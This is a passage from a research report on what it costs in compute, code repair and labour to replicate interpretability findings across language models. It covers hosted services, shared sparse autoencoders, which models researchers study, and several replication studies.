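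*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, includes two mixture-of-experts models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, covers a larger model. None of these collections covers Llama 405B or DeepSeek R1, the two biggest models on NDIF's June list.

Downloading an existing collection of transcoders or autoencoders can save a day of training at the start of a check. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses public transcoders from several groups and covers eleven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Using a whole collection still takes memory. A 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B takes up 1.9 GB at 16 bits, and a set for all 42 layers takes up 79 GB, more than four times as much as the model.

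Some checks don't even require a download. Neuronpedia, a free open-source website, hosts the Gemma Scope collections and many others. It runs the models itself, so users need "no setup and no GPU", according to its documentation. Suppose a team has labelled a feature in Gemma 3 "online scams and fraudulent emails", one of Google DeepMind's own examples. A sceptic can look up the texts that activate the feature most strongly, then type in a genuine bank notice, a clumsy but honest request for money and a scam written in French. If the feature activates on the honest request, the label is too narrow or wrong. The sceptic can also strengthen the feature and see whether the model starts writing scams. These tests take minutes. Neuronpedia also has data on 8.6 million individual neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, so it is useful for checking claims that don't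 involve autoencoders.

Sharing dictionaries saves researchers computing time and labour, but it also exposes them to the same errors. If an autoencoder misses a concept or splits it up oddly, agreement among the people who use it will mean less than it seems to. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues inspected a sample of features by hand and found no discernible pattern in about 10%. Checking a claim properly may therefore mean training a second autoencoder with different settings, which takes the computing time and labour that sharing the first one saved.

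Hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire once ran a website where users could steer Llama 3 8B through the model's features. The company has since deprecated the demo and its API, according to a February 2026 notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### The researcher's time

For Dotsinski and colleagues, working on the code was probably a bigger burden than getting the GPU. The original team had released its code, but it was split across several branches for different experiments, and many scripts needed substantial changes to run properly. Dotsinski and colleagues merged the branches, added missing experiments, corrected errors that had produced mismatched results and rewrote the plotting scripts in another language.

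The team also found a problem in the data that no error message would have revealed. The original paper stated that it used prompts the model completed correctly before a false statement was added. This was true of 9,137 out of 10,000 prompts for Pythia 6.9B, but only 5,179 for GPT-2 small. The team had to build new datasets before it could test the claim as written. It did not record its working hours, but at an assumed $40 an hour, seven hours of work would cost more than the $267 of GPU time.

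Moving an experiment to another model takes extra work. An experiment built on TransformerLens cannot run on a new architecture until someone adds support for it. NNsight works with any PyTorch network, but the user has to use each developer's names for the model's parts. Layer 6 is `model.layers[6]` in a Llama model and `transformer.h[6]` in GPT-2, so a script written for one will fail on the other. The nnterp library gives the parts common names across the model families it supports.

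Makou and colleagues write that combining such libraries requires translating names, converting one tool's output into another's input and putting the steps in the right order. Their software, Murano, does some of this. In one of their examples, it needed 10 statements where plain NNsight needed 14. They did not measure whether it saves time, and four extra statements are unlikely to stop people from checking each other's work.

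Sometimes the difficulty is finding out what has already been published. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares ways of reading features from a model. Its researchers had to pick Gemma transcoders by hand because their version of SAELens, the standard library for loading autoencoders, couldn't load them. They also believed that nobody had published transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama Scope, a collection they were already using for autoencoders, had included a full set a year earlier.

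This work brings little credit. A careful reimplementation can take as long as a new study, and it may not lead to a publication if it confirms the original result. Some researchers do it because they need the code for something else, such as a library they are building. Others are still learning to do research. For example, four of the five people on the "Competition of Mechanisms" reproduction had student addresses at the University of Amsterdam.

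Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies, is trying to make this kind of work routine. During a replication fellowship it ran in the summer of 2026, it found incomplete codebases, parameters that differed from those in the paper, and studies with no public code. The group repaired several of these studies and now wants to rerun them whenever a new model comes out. It estimates that this would cost $0 to $5,000 per paper, with a few experiments costing more. A trusted undergraduate would start the runs overnight and check the results, and a more experienced colleague would read everything before publication. The group planned to begin that autumn with one part-time student and a small computing budget.

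The estimate excludes the most laborious part of repeating a study, which is getting the code to work. It is also of little use for estimating the cost of patching a very large model, because most of the group's examples need only a model's outputs. One example tests whether a monitor can still catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The cost of such experiments is mainly what the developer charges for using the model.

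### What coding agents change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can do much of the repair work, such as merging branches, translating plotting scripts and replacing one model's layer names with another's. Second Look Research expects that adding a new model to a study it has already replicated will take a single command, or at most one request to Anthropic's Claude.

Agents are less helpful when the paper leaves something out. If it doesn't give the steering strength, an agent can try a hundred values until one reproduces the published curve. But that match is weak evidence, since the search would have stopped there whether or not the original setting was sound. The checker needs to know what the agent tried and to decide beforehand what would count as a failure. The faulty GPT-2 dataset poses a similar problem, because code that uses it runs without errors and someone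 has to think to compare the prompts with the paper's description of them.

Second Look Research found that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering, and it regards competent analysis as the bottleneck. If AI agents make reruns easy, the same few people will have more results to interpret. Agents may also make it practical to rewrite a study's code from scratch, which is more likely to expose bugs than running the original again.

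### Which costs hosting removes

A shared service like NDIF spares users the spending and engineering work that grow with the size of the model. For Llama 405B, these are the $44 an hour for two machines and the work of splitting the model between them. Users also stop paying for idle GPUs while they think. For a check like the one on "Competition of Mechanisms", which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, the service saves a few hundred dollars but no labour.

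Some computations need more memory than even the host has. Loading Llama 405B at 16 bits leaves 318 GB free on NDIF's largest machine, but gradients for all the weights would need another 810 GB. Gradients for activations should fit if the prompts are short.

To train a new sparse autoencoder, the host would have to run eight billion tokens through Llama 405B, which takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, that is 4,500 GPU-hours, or $12,300 at the October rate. Training the autoencoder itself would add to this. A machine with eight of these GPUs would take more than three weeks to run the tokens, but everyone could use the autoencoder afterwards.

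Even with hosted access, someone checking a study still has to repair any broken code and work out any settings that nobody wrote down, and the replication counts for no more in a job application. Checks take the least effort where other people have already done the work, which for now mostly means Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen models. Someone with a few weeks and no grant can check a claim about one of these models. A check of the same claim about Llama 405B could run on free hardware but still need a dictionary that no public collection provides.

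## Which models researchers study: evidence from papers and usage records

Evidence on whether researchers concentrate on the few models that are easiest to check is patchy. The main survey of interpretability papers dates from 2024, and newer counts cover related subjects. One small pilot in Europe recorded what researchers did when they had free access to models of different sizes.

### The survey of 184 papers

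To show why a service like NDIF was needed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at which models interpretability researchers had been using. They started with the 411 works in the bibliography of a 2024 review of the field by Ferrando and colleagues. They kept 184 papers after removing works without model experiments, works from before 2019, and those that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers.

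In 60.6% of the reviewed papers published since February 2023, the largest open-weight model studied scored below 40% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Only a small group of papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

Model sizes support the same conclusion. In 2019–2020, the median open-weight language model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

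These figures describe a past period, and even for that period they need careful interpretation. Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). Researchers who published that spring had probably run most of their experiments before it was available, so part of the 60.6% reflects which models they could use at the time. The sample may also lean towards small models. Reviews tend to cite the papers that introduced a method, and researchers developing a method often pick a small model because it runs quickly. Reviews are less likely to cite later papers that apply the method to newer models.

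Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took scores from two public leaderboards and averaged them when both listed a model. A few models appeared on neither, so each received the score of the model closest to it in size. Most of these resembled BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. Size is a rough guide to ability. On an easy school science test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 73% and GPT-2 small, about a quarter of its size, got 3%. (A score can fall below the guessing rate because the models had to write the answer themselves.) Still, the BERT-style models are mostly small and old, and text-generating models from the same period scored close to chance on MMLU, so the substituted scores probably moved few papers across the 40% line.

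Scoring each paper by its largest model could shift the result in either direction. A paper with ten experiments on GPT-2 and one on a Llama model counts as a Llama paper, which hides some of the work on small models. But a paper that used an old 66-billion-parameter model alongside a more capable one with 13 billion would get the older model's score.

A more basic problem is that MMLU measures how much a model knows, while the value of studying a model depends on the research question. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small got 92% on the task with Mary and John, 0% on addition, and 6% on multiple-choice questions that state the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). It is therefore suitable for studying the first task but not the other two. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that Pythia's developers built it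 for research on learning and interpretability and did not optimise it for benchmarks. A researcher who wants to know when a mechanism appears during training has good reason to use Pythia, but in the survey the resulting paper would count as one more on a weak model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers may partly explain why researchers kept using weak models. However, they were building a service to remove those barriers, and the survey did not ask researchers why they chose their models. Cost is a plausible explanation for the lack of work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It is a less convincing explanation for why researchers stayed below the 40% line on MMLU, because Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60% and fits on a single GPU. People who kept using GPT-2 after that probably had reasons other than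 cost.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

We found no count of interpretability papers by model family for 2025 or 2026, so we don't know the current shares for GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Several related counts exist, but each measures something else.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about existing models. Its creators ranked the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, then used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from the 972 papers that looked most relevant. Among language models, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families were clearly the most studied, and most findings were based on a single model. Many of the findings concern only outputs, not internals, and the GPT family includes closed models. The ranking may also have favoured some families, because papers scored higher for mentioning well-known models, and "llama-3" was one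 of the keywords.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles from one subfield, the study of what language models know about syntax, published up to July 2025. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) for 62%. The review attributes BERT's popularity to its early release, good performance and usefulness for many kinds of question. Because the percentages pool all years and research on the topic peaked in 2022, they show which models the accumulated knowledge is about but are weak evidence of which models researchers chose in 2025. The review also found that studies of newer, text-generating models had become more common than studies of BERT-like ones.

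The most recent figures cover all kinds of research. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors used a language model as a research tool or studied one. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026. The right-hand column adds up to more than 100% because each paper it covers used at least two model families.

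| Model family | Papers that used one family | Papers that used several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Most of these papers have nothing to do with interpretability. The GPT row consists mainly of OpenAI's closed models, so it gives no figure for GPT-2, and Pythia has no row. Llama's share of the papers that used several families fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%, while Qwen almost caught up with GPT. Interpretability researchers may also be moving from Llama to Qwen, although public sparse autoencoders and other tools give them, unlike other scientists, a reason to stay with particular models. Among papers that used one family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese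 open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China.

Individual papers show that a model is still in use, but not what share of research uses it, because the models studied vary widely from paper to paper. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) uses GPT-2 small for three tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) studies how Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters count characters, using a single 48 GB card. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (July) covers 23 models from six families.

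### The European pilot

eDIF provides the closest thing to evidence of what researchers choose when a larger model is free and already loaded. It is a European service built with NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot that ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They recruited by email and on Discord, a chat platform, and received 29 applications. They chose 16 researchers from seven countries, partly for their expertise and partly because their proposed experiments would run on the available machines.

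The server had eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Three models were available for most of the pilot:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 141 GB | 5 |

The two larger ones are Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. A GPU could not hold parts of two models at once, so the three models occupied all eight GPUs, although their weights would have filled only about 157 of the 384 GB. GPT-2 small took up a whole 48 GB GPU. The team also hosted Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, on a partner university's machines for further tests.

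Participants received tutorial notebooks on two example projects, one about gender bias and one about "protective instinct" in a model's neurons. In their own work, they mostly used activation patching and the logit lens. The logit lens decodes a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to show which word the model would predict at that point. Some participants also trained probes or worked with sparse autoencoders.

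Use was light in May and grew until the last week, when the server received more than 700 requests in one day. Just one of the 16 users could send that many, because the number of requests depends on how users write their code. Someone who patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in a separate request would send 720 requests in five sweeps. The server processed most requests successfully, though models occasionally froze. Downloading activations sometimes took as long as 30 minutes, and users asked for automatic retries after a lost connection.

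Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. Heithoff and colleagues don't report the number of requests per model, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Those who gave feedback rated the introduction and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and all of them wanted to keep their access. About half estimated that the service had saved them 10–30% of their time, another 33% estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded. The percentages would fit six people, with three, two and one in these groups. The 83.3% who said they had partly integrated the service into their research would then be five of the six. These few people had volunteered for the pilot and stayed interested enough to answer, so their opinions are weak evidence of what researchers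 in general think.

### Why the participants used the smaller models

People in the pilot used the 70-billion-parameter model less, even though they didn't have to buy GPUs or split the model across them. The usual explanation, that large models require too much hardware and setup, therefore doesn't account for the lower use in the pilot.

Reliability may have been one reason. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, and the largest model was spread over five. But the 8-billion-parameter model also ran on more than one GPU and was still popular, so crashes can't be the only reason.

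Slow downloads probably also discouraged people from using the larger models. Saving one vector per layer for a single token takes about 18 KB in GPT-2 small, 262 KB in the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.3 MB in the 70-billion-parameter model. For the same text and connection, a download that took 25 seconds with GPT-2 small would take about 30 minutes with the 70-billion-parameter model. Participants who needed only a score could have avoided the long download by having the server calculate it.

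Habit and teaching could produce the same pattern. A newcomer who learns the method on one model has working code for it and may not want to adapt it to another. If the tutorials used one of the smaller models, some participants may have stayed with it.

For other participants, the small model may have been the right choice. Researchers already know a lot about how GPT-2 small handles certain tasks, so it is a good model for testing new tools. It also makes sense to debug an experiment on a small model before running it on a large one. The pilot lasted just over six weeks and activity was still rising at the end, so some participants may have run out of time before they moved to a larger model.

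The available data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to have records of which model each person tried first, how often requests to each model failed and whether people later moved to a larger one. The participants' requests offer a hint, since they asked for compact modern models such as Qwen and Gemma 3 as well as larger ones, and wanted to switch between models within a session. A host that wants users to check claims on more models may therefore do better to offer modest-sized models from several families than to add one giant model.

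### Arguments for studying the same few models

Biologists have learned a great deal by concentrating on a few species, such as the fruit fly and the mouse. Thousands of laboratories share the same strains, techniques and background knowledge, so each new result can build on the others. Interpretability researchers can make a similar case for concentrating on GPT-2 small. The reanalyses of the claim about Mary and John were possible because many people had the same model and understood the same task.

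Shared models also make methods comparable. Researchers used to test each new method in their own way, so it was hard to tell whether methods were improving. Mueller and colleagues ran competing methods on the same tasks, using four open-weight models from four developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. In one of their two comparisons, methods had to find where a model represents a variable, such as the position of the right answer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's neurons. This result would mean very little if the features and neurons had come from different models.

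Researchers can also test new methods against what is already known about a well-studied model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* used GPT-2 small, but its experiments ran on H100 GPUs, each of which could hold a model hundreds of times larger, so hardware didn't force the choice. Earlier researchers had described circuits for the tasks, and a method for recovering mechanisms needs a known result for comparison. Those descriptions may be incomplete, however, as the one for the Mary and John circuit is.

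### Arguments against it

Biologists have reason to expect some of the same genes and mechanisms in fruit flies and humans because the two share ancestors. Language models have no such shared ancestry, although most are transformers and learn from similar text, so researchers have to test each time how far a finding extends to other models. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the field often fails to distinguish what is true of one model from what is true of models in general.

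Pythia's design could mislead researchers who study no other model. In each Pythia layer, the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron work in parallel, so neither can use the other's output from that layer. In GPT-2 and Llama, the perceptron comes after the attention heads and can use their output within the same layer. A mechanism with an attention step followed by a perceptron step can therefore fit into one layer of Llama, but would need at least two in Pythia. Researchers who had studied only Pythia might conclude that language models always spread this mechanism over several layers, when the spread results from Pythia's parallel design.

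Old models also lack many of the abilities that people now most want to understand. GPT-2 small can't add two numbers reliably, so researchers can't use it to study how a model adds correctly. Mueller and colleagues point out that, even on tasks it can do, it may work differently from larger models trained on more text. They also warn that if researchers keep studying the same tasks, their methods may improve only for those tasks. They included multiple-choice questions and a science test in their benchmark because hardly anyone had studied them.

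Researchers depend on a few companies for new models. Lambert's timeline lists 18 key open-weight releases from eight companies between February 2023 and August 2026. Meta's last release on the list is Llama 3.1, from July 2024, and all four 2026 releases come from two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot. If a company stops releasing weights, researchers can keep using the copies they have, but a field built around that company's models will gradually fall behind. Governments could also restrict open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated banning them last summer and decided against it.

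The companies also decide what to publish besides the weights, and none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for its training data. This limits research on where a mechanism came from. If a model has learned an odd association between two names, a researcher with only the weights can find the association but can't look for the training sentences that produced it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that weights are only sometimes enough for mechanistic work, because some questions also need the training data or code. This is a good reason to keep using Pythia despite its age, since its developers published its training data and code.

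A small standard set of models from several developers, like the one in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, would keep some of the benefits of concentrating on a single family, such as comparisons and shared tools, and would expose at least some quirks of individual models. A claim about GPT-2 small has to be tested on GPT-2 small, but relying on one model becomes a problem when researchers use the evidence to support a claim about language models in general. Michaelov and colleagues find that researchers often don't examine their choice of model, and recommend treating it as a critical part of the method and explaining it in the paper.

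### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The survey of 184 papers compared the models researchers studied with the best available. The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

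On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models could be further behind the most capable systems.

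Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at 6–7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. A possible reason for the difference is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make some open-weight models look better than they are.

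All of these estimates are much shorter than the distance between the closed frontier and the models that researchers can easily study. Raschka gives the lag of two older models on the day of their release. Because the closed model that first matched each score stays the same, the lag grows by one day every day:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | about 930 days |
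| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | about 810 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |

The first two were the largest models on NDIF's list in June 2026. Both are more than two years behind the closed frontier by this measure, and GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B are further behind. Most of the gap therefore comes from which open-weight models researchers use and hosts provide, and only a few months of it from what companies withhold.

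Closing the rest of the gap would require hosting newer models, which are hard to fit in memory. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 2,200 GB at 16 bits, about twice the memory of NDIF's largest machine. At 8 bits, they would take up 1,100 of the machine's 1,128 GB, leaving 28 GB for everyone's experiments. Two models with similar index scores can do similar things but may do them in different ways, so a finding about Kimi or Ergo would still need a separate test before anyone could apply it to Claude.

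## Replication experiments on the same and on different models

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the "Competition of Mechanisms" study on its two original models and then on a newer one. They therefore tested both whether the original finding was sound and whether it holds for another model.

### A learned fact against a false statement

Ortu and colleagues, who published the original study in 2024, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can answer "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the first sentence. Dotsinski and colleagues restate the findings as four claims:

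- The fact is strongest at the words for the subject ("iPhone"), and the false answer at the place where it appears in the prompt ("Google").
- Attention heads affect the outcome more than multilayer perceptrons do.
- A few heads in the later layers largely decide it. They all attend to the false answer, and those that favour the fact work by lowering the false answer's score.
- The pattern holds from GPT-2 small to Pythia 6.9B.

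Dotsinski and colleagues had to rebuild the faulty dataset before testing these claims, because GPT-2 small had learned the fact in only 5,179 of its 10,000 original prompts. If a model hasn't learned who developed a product, no fact competes with the false answer. They pooled the prompts for both models and filtered them again for each model, keeping a prompt if the model had learned the fact and gave one of the two candidate answers after the false sentence. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, 10,697 for Pythia and 13,120 for Llama 3.1 8B.

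To compare attention with the perceptrons, they calculated what each part of a layer adds to the two answers:

$$\Delta = \text{added logit(Google)} - \text{added logit(Apple)}$$

A positive Δ favours the false answer. In GPT-2 small, Δ was close to zero in the first five layers. It later peaked at about 1.3 for attention, in layers 7 and 9, but never exceeded about 0.7 for the perceptrons. In Pythia, the values were smaller and spread over more layers, but attention still had larger values than the perceptrons.

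To test whether two GPT-2 heads suppress copying, both teams multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five. They call this ablation, although it strengthens the heads. If the heads do suppress copying, the model should give the factual answer more often. Ortu and colleagues reported that the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. On the corrected data, it rose from 5% to 46%.

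The claim that the fact is strongest at the subject replicated less well. It did not hold in Pythia, and Dotsinski and colleagues note that the original results didn't show it either. It held in GPT-2 small, at least in the early layers, but probably only because the subject often contained the answer. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and products such as the "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" include the maker's name. For prompts about arts and entertainment, such as those about a celebrity's citizenship, neither answer was strong at the subject.

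The topic also determined how well the intervention on the two heads worked. The intervention made the fact the more common answer in three categories, all related to vehicles or technology. In every other category, the model still mostly repeated the false statement.

Wording also had a large effect. The intervention brought factual answers to 50% when the prompt used "Validate" instead of "Redefine", but to only 31% when it used "Review". When the researchers turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the fact in 50% of cases without any intervention, so rephrasing the prompt did about as much as changing the heads. Doing both raised the factual share to 94%, counting only prompts where the model gave one of the two answers. It gave neither in about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, which fits the claim that these heads suppress copying and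 don't retrieve the fact.

Rerunning the original code on the original data would not have revealed most of this, because the same skewed prompts would have produced the same pattern. Features from sparse autoencoders can similarly depend on the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat conversations. It didn't carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

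### The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

The two answers also competed in Llama 3.1 8B, but the few decisive attention heads were much harder to find than in Pythia 6.9B. Llama is only slightly larger, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

| Claim | GPT-2 small | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is strongest at the subject | In early layers, probably because of the product names | No | No |
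| Attention matters more than the perceptrons | Yes | Yes, over more layers | Little activity in either until about layer 23 |
| A few heads decide the outcome | Yes | Yes, with more heads involved | One head stands out, but changing it has little effect |

Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the head that most favoured the false answer. In a separate test, they strengthened the two heads that most favoured the fact. These interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

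This may be because Llama spreads the work over many heads, or because the method missed the important ones. The researchers chose heads using the logit lens, which earlier work had found unreliable on larger models. About half of the two answers' final logit values appeared only in Llama's last layer, so the lens may have missed what the earlier layers were doing. Patching each of the model's 1,024 heads would help separate these explanations because it directly measures the effect on the output.

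A narrower version of the original claim about GPT-2 and Pythia still holds. The result on Llama is evidence against extending it to language models in general, although Llama may have such heads that this method fails to detect.

### Two well-known findings, repeated with new code

In 2026, Makou and colleagues repeated parts of two well-known studies to demonstrate their software, Murano. They built the experiments in their own framework, so an error in the original scripts would not automatically reappear in their results.

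For the claim about Mary and John, they replaced each head's output at the last word of the sentence with its output from a corrupted prompt. The logit difference fell most for the three name mover heads, as the original study had reported, and rose most for two "negative name movers", which work against the right name. These two, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, are the heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened. The pair therefore seems to lower the score of a word from the prompt in two different tasks, which is better evidence of what the heads do than either study gives alone.

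A more specific prediction held only in part. In the original account, heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from "John" by changing the name movers' queries, which determine where a head attends, and not their values, which determine what it copies. Makou and colleagues patched the two routes separately. Patching the route through the values made no measurable difference, as predicted. Patching the route through the queries lowered the logit difference for two of the name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, but raised it by 4.9% for the third.

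Makou and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all three name movers together with average values. The logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Wang and colleagues had used a different replacement and seen a fall of only 5%, which they explained by backup heads taking over. The new result is compatible with that explanation but doesn't test it. Makou and colleagues conclude only that the experiment doesn't show that the name movers are necessary.

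The second study, by Marks and Tegmark (2024), concerned a direction in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B that separates true statements from false ones. To find it, one averages the activations for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. Makou and colleagues used statements about cities and their negations. They then added the direction while the model read false statements about Spanish–English translations, and measured how far its judgement moved:

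$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, with direction}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

Here *D* is the model's probability of answering "TRUE" minus its probability of answering "FALSE". An effect of 1 means the model treats the false statements as it normally treats true ones.

| Intervention | Original effect | Repeated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
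| Subtract it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Both results are within 0.03 of the original. The study's probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons. A difference that large would hardly matter to the claim that a probe can tell true from false statements, but it could reverse a claim that one kind of probe is a few points better than another.

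### In what respects a finding can carry over

How should one describe a result like the one on Llama, where the competition between answers recurred but the concentration in a few heads apparently didn't? The five respects in which Trott says two circuits can match are useful here. Applied to the name movers, they look like this:

| Respect | What a second model would have to show |
|---|---|
| Function | It has heads that copy the right name |
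| Position | They are at a similar depth |
| Development | They appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | Earlier heads that detect the repeated name feed into them |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy a corresponding region of weight space |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms alike. Similarity in the other respects is further evidence, and a claim can hold in some of them and fail in others. Induction heads are the strongest candidates for general mechanisms. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next, and they work with a head that attends to the previous token. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and after similar amounts of training.

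Trott's experiment with small Pythia models took the easiest case, because the models differ only in size and random starting point. At 16 points during training, Trott gave each model ten English stories and measured how much attention every head paid to the immediately preceding token. For a sentence of *n* tokens, where *A(i, j)* is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A(i,\, i-1).$$

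A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. In all four model sizes, the highest head score rose sharply between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation across all the models. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached higher scores.

The heads' positions were less regular. Even among the nine smallest models, which had the same design and training data, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Researchers replicating the result on an unrelated model therefore have little reason to expect a head in the same place.

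The training curves of two models with the same design had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models of different sizes 0.95. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so the shared timing is better evidence than these figures. Trott considers what a head contributes to the model's predictions essential, but the experiment did not test this. It identified heads by where they attend.

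Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon map the circuits of any new model, so nobody would need to generalise from an old one. Trott replies that researchers would still need terms for comparing the maps. Another difficulty is that current tools can produce very different maps of the same model.

### One model, one tool and many answers

Mahale had a legal reason for searching for the Mary and John circuit under thousands of combinations of settings. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. But it would be of little use if a second competent analyst with the same model and software would have documented a different circuit.

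Mahale expresses the disagreement among the resulting statements as a flip rate. Pick two combinations of settings at random, and the flip rate is the chance that their statements don't match:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

*N* is the number of combinations that produced a circuit, and *n_c* is the number that led to statement *c*. If all combinations lead to the same statement, *F* is 0. If half lead to one statement and half to another, *F* is about 0.5. With the nine statements that occurred in this study, the maximum is about 0.89. The measured value for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task was 0.73.

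Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment and set 0.20 as the threshold above which the statements would count as unstable. Under a separate rule, a claim is fit to file only if at least 80% of the combinations agree on it, even at the loosest tolerance. The most common statement reached 41% agreement.

If every analyst used the same performance measure, the most influential choice, the flip rate would fall only to 0.59. Drawing a different random sample of prompts hardly mattered. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from choices that each have a precedent in published code.

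Mahale tested whether the circuits were all versions of one mechanism, described in different ways, by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. The circuits don't appear to be interchangeable. Two circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences on average, but that is almost exactly what one would expect by chance from their overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

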